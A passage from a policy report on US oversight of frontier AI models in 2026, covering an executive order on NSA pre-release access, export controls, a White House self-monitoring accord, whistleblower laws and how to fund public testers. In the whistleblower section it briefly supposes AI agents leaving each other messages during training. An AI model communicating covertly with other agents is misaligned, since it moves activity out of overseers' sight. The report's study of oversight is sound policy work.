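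### How does the federal government get to see new models?

Washington has relied on requests instead of legal duties. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order sets out a process for models that are very good at hacking:

1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model passes the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
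3. The government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access.
4. The developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which it selects together with the government.
5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that Trump's executive order on AI does not penalize companies that decline to take part, but that those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the government can assess a model and classify it as covered without the developer's consent, and may not tell the developer. It also reports that Trump refused to sign an earlier draft,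 which asked for 90 days of access, because he feared losing America's lead over China.

The process can give governments information they badly need, because testers get the model before any outside customer does. But the benchmark measures only hacking, so officials would learn little about whether the model helps people make biological weapons or how the company has used it internally.

Congress provided no new money for the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies have to use their existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse it must run to share information about software flaws. According to the report, the reviews could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

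### How voluntary was it in practice?

The government went beyond the voluntary process within ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public for 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. The administration cleared the model's general release on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

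Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. He is probably right that OpenAI was under pressure, since a company that might lose its best products for three weeks has a strong reason to agree to a 12-day delay. But the export controls rest on a different legal power, and Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate.

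Pressure of this kind is a poor substitute for a law. An essay in Just Security argues that the administration would have needed existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress to legally require the reviews. A company that believes the courts would support it might refuse a review, and a later president could quickly end the arrangement.

Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work because the administration has kept the rules secret. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that by August about 100 organisations had early access to the most capable models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing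 them.

Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing the government's hacking benchmark could show foreign intelligence services which attacks the government knows how to detect. But the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role, according to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026). The NSA's director also helps to set the standard and then decides who meets it. The proposal described earlier, published by the Federation of American Scientists, would give the testing to outside research centres, partly because an error by the NSA might otherwise go unnoticed.

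De Mooy proposes that the government publish the threshold but keep the test secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government states publicly how strong an encryption product or how fast a computer must be before a company needs permission to export it, but keeps its methods of assessment classified. She also proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. After the 30 days, the company could release its model unless officials cited a specific law that allowed them to stop it.

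These rules would also limit political abuse. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Nobody has shown that the June export controls were retaliation, but the government can't easily disprove it without published criteria.

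### What did companies promise in the White House accord?

In the accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to supervise themselves: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document under which each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hires an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that any problems are fixed.

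The accord's text names no government body to monitor compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also sets no common testing method and leaves companies to find their own auditors. Since the auditors report to the companies' boards, the accord may help the companies learn more about their own models without giving officials any new information.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. They agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee review its compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In early December, it was too soon to know whether the companies would keep these commitments.

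The best argument for the accord is speed. Companies agreed to outside audits in one afternoon, while the audits Illinois requires don't begin until 2028. The accord also costs taxpayers almost nothing. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also written for Cato, Londono (2026) calls the resulting path to self-regulation "in many ways a positive step".

A company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, including about their own practices, but a promise to "aim to" do something is hard to break. The accord would be more useful to officials if each company gave them its auditor's findings and published the auditor's name, fee and terms of access, because a refusal would then at least be visible.

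The administration's next chance to add such conditions may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February.

### Can employees tell governments what they see?

Officials often do not know what to ask for, and reporting duties don't solve this problem. Employees can help. If an employee tells a regulator that agents have been leaving each other messages during training, the regulator knows which records to request. The government spends very little to get such a tip and can use the records to confirm or refute it.

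SB 53's whistleblower protections cover fewer people than its supporters first intended. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computers for a training run may be the first to see a safety problem but probably isn't covered, and neither are contractors.

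Other laws fill some of these gaps:

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who work on the most serious safety risks | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and breaches of SB 53 |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law or regulation |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Suspected breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
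| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 |
| US securities law | Anyone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Suspected breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors |

California's general whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking, but much dangerous behaviour by AI companies is legal. An employee who thinks a training run is reckless may be unable to name a law it breaks. New York's law is better suited to AI in this respect because it also covers dangers to public safety.

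Anthropic's stock market listing gave its employees another reason to consider reporting to the SEC. A listed company must tell investors about its important risks, so a false statement about safety could also be a securities violation. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. California offers no such award under SB 53. Even if California paid 30%, an employee would receive only $300,000 from a single maximum fine, which is small compared with the stock that an experienced researcher might lose.

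Employees of AI companies can report concerns in several places. SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers to federal officials or Congress. It would entitle those who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and twice their lost pay.

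Confidentiality agreements can still keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and threatened to take away the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. A law could void such terms for reports to regulators at almost no cost.

A whistleblower may be mistaken, hold a grudge or see only part of a project, and a regulator without technical staff can't tell these cases from a serious warning. Tips also arrive unpredictably, so officials can't use them to regularly track where AI is heading.

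### Who should pay for public experts?

Every measure described so far works better if the government employs people who can judge the evidence. Paying them through congressional appropriations creates the fewest conflicts of interest, because no company can withdraw the money and voters can hold Congress responsible for it. But funding falls short when Congress has other priorities, which is why CAISI still had about $10 million a year after the summer's break-ins.

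Secondments and reserve corps can give governments more expertise on a small budget. In a reserve corps, experts keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government for part of the year. If 100 reservists each gave 30 days a year, they would supply 3,000 working days, about as many as 13 full-time employees. Reservists could also get security clearances in advance, to avoid a long wait when something goes wrong.

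But many reservists would spend the rest of the year working for companies they might have to examine. Critics raised a similar concern in 2025, when the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI. University researchers and former employees without stock would have fewer conflicts of interest, but a corps limited to them would be smaller, and its members would know less about the newest models.

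The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, a bipartisan bill, would create a nonprofit foundation to support NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Companies, philanthropies and individuals could give to the foundation, which could then pay for research and fellowships that NIST's own budget does not cover. Several American agencies already have such foundations, which have paid for much useful science.

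Company money can bias an agency's research even when it comes through a foundation. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled a $100 million trial of the health effects of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had pledged most of the money through the foundation that supports NIH. A review found that NIH staff had courted the industry early on, and that the trial could have shown benefits for the heart while missing harms such as cancer. Staff who wanted the money had designed a study that the donors would like, without the companies having to threaten anyone.

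Donors can also refuse to pay for a particular study. The National Football League pledged $30 million to the same foundation for research that included brain injuries. In 2015 the league declined to pay for a large study led by a scientist who had criticised it, and NIH had to use its own funds.

AI testing would be even more exposed to donors' influence, because the likely donors include the companies whose models the government tests. Suppose CAISI added $15 million a year from the foundation to its $10 million from Congress. At IFP's cost per employee, it could support about 55 people instead of 22, but it would lose the additional 33 if the donors left. Its director would know this when deciding how to word a harsh report about a donor's model, even if the donor never mentioned money.

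If a philanthropic funder such as Coefficient paid the centre's staff, officials who already accuse the safety donors of buying influence would have an easy reason to dismiss the centre's findings.

The foundation could still do some good if Congress limited what the foundation could fund. It could fund research on how to measure AI abilities, which helps every tester and does not require judging any one company. Congress would pay for the tests themselves. The foundation should also pool its gifts so that no donor could pick a project, and publish each donor's name and the amount given.

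### Would fees on AI companies work better?

Fees differ from gifts because companies have to pay them whether or not they like the results. In the best-known American example, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and those fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its drug reviews.

The fees let the FDA hire many more reviewers and approve drugs faster. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The law also protects public funding by letting the FDA collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level.

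But the companies gained a say in what the FDA does with the money. Congress renews the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals, including review deadlines, with the industry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter was right, the deadlines caused the harm rather than the payments themselves, but the industry got those deadlines partly in return for paying.

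AI companies would have the same interest in quick reviews. The federal access period has already been cut from 90 days to 30. Congress could charge fees without giving companies this bargaining power by setting the rate as a share of revenue and leaving the testing schedule to the agency.

A levy could raise enough at a very low rate. Suppose companies paid 0.1% of their AI revenue above $500 million. A start-up with $50 million in sales would pay nothing, and a company with $50 billion would pay $49.5 million. Two such companies would more than cover the $84 million that IFP wants for a fully equipped centre. An agency with so few payers would still be vulnerable if one of them shrank, so Congress would need to let it build a reserve.

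New York has partly done this. Its Department of Financial Services already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, and the RAISE Act lets it bill large AI developers for the cost of the new office. The office will be one of the first tests of whether AI companies can pay for their own oversight without controlling it.

Fees would not protect the testers from politicians, because a president who can move CAISI's senior officials into the White House could still do so if AI companies paid their salaries. Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term, although American courts have become more willing to let presidents dismiss agency heads. A legal duty to publish an unclassified conclusion within, say, 60 days of each test would probably be more durable. A president could still order the centre not to publish, but the public would know which report was missing.
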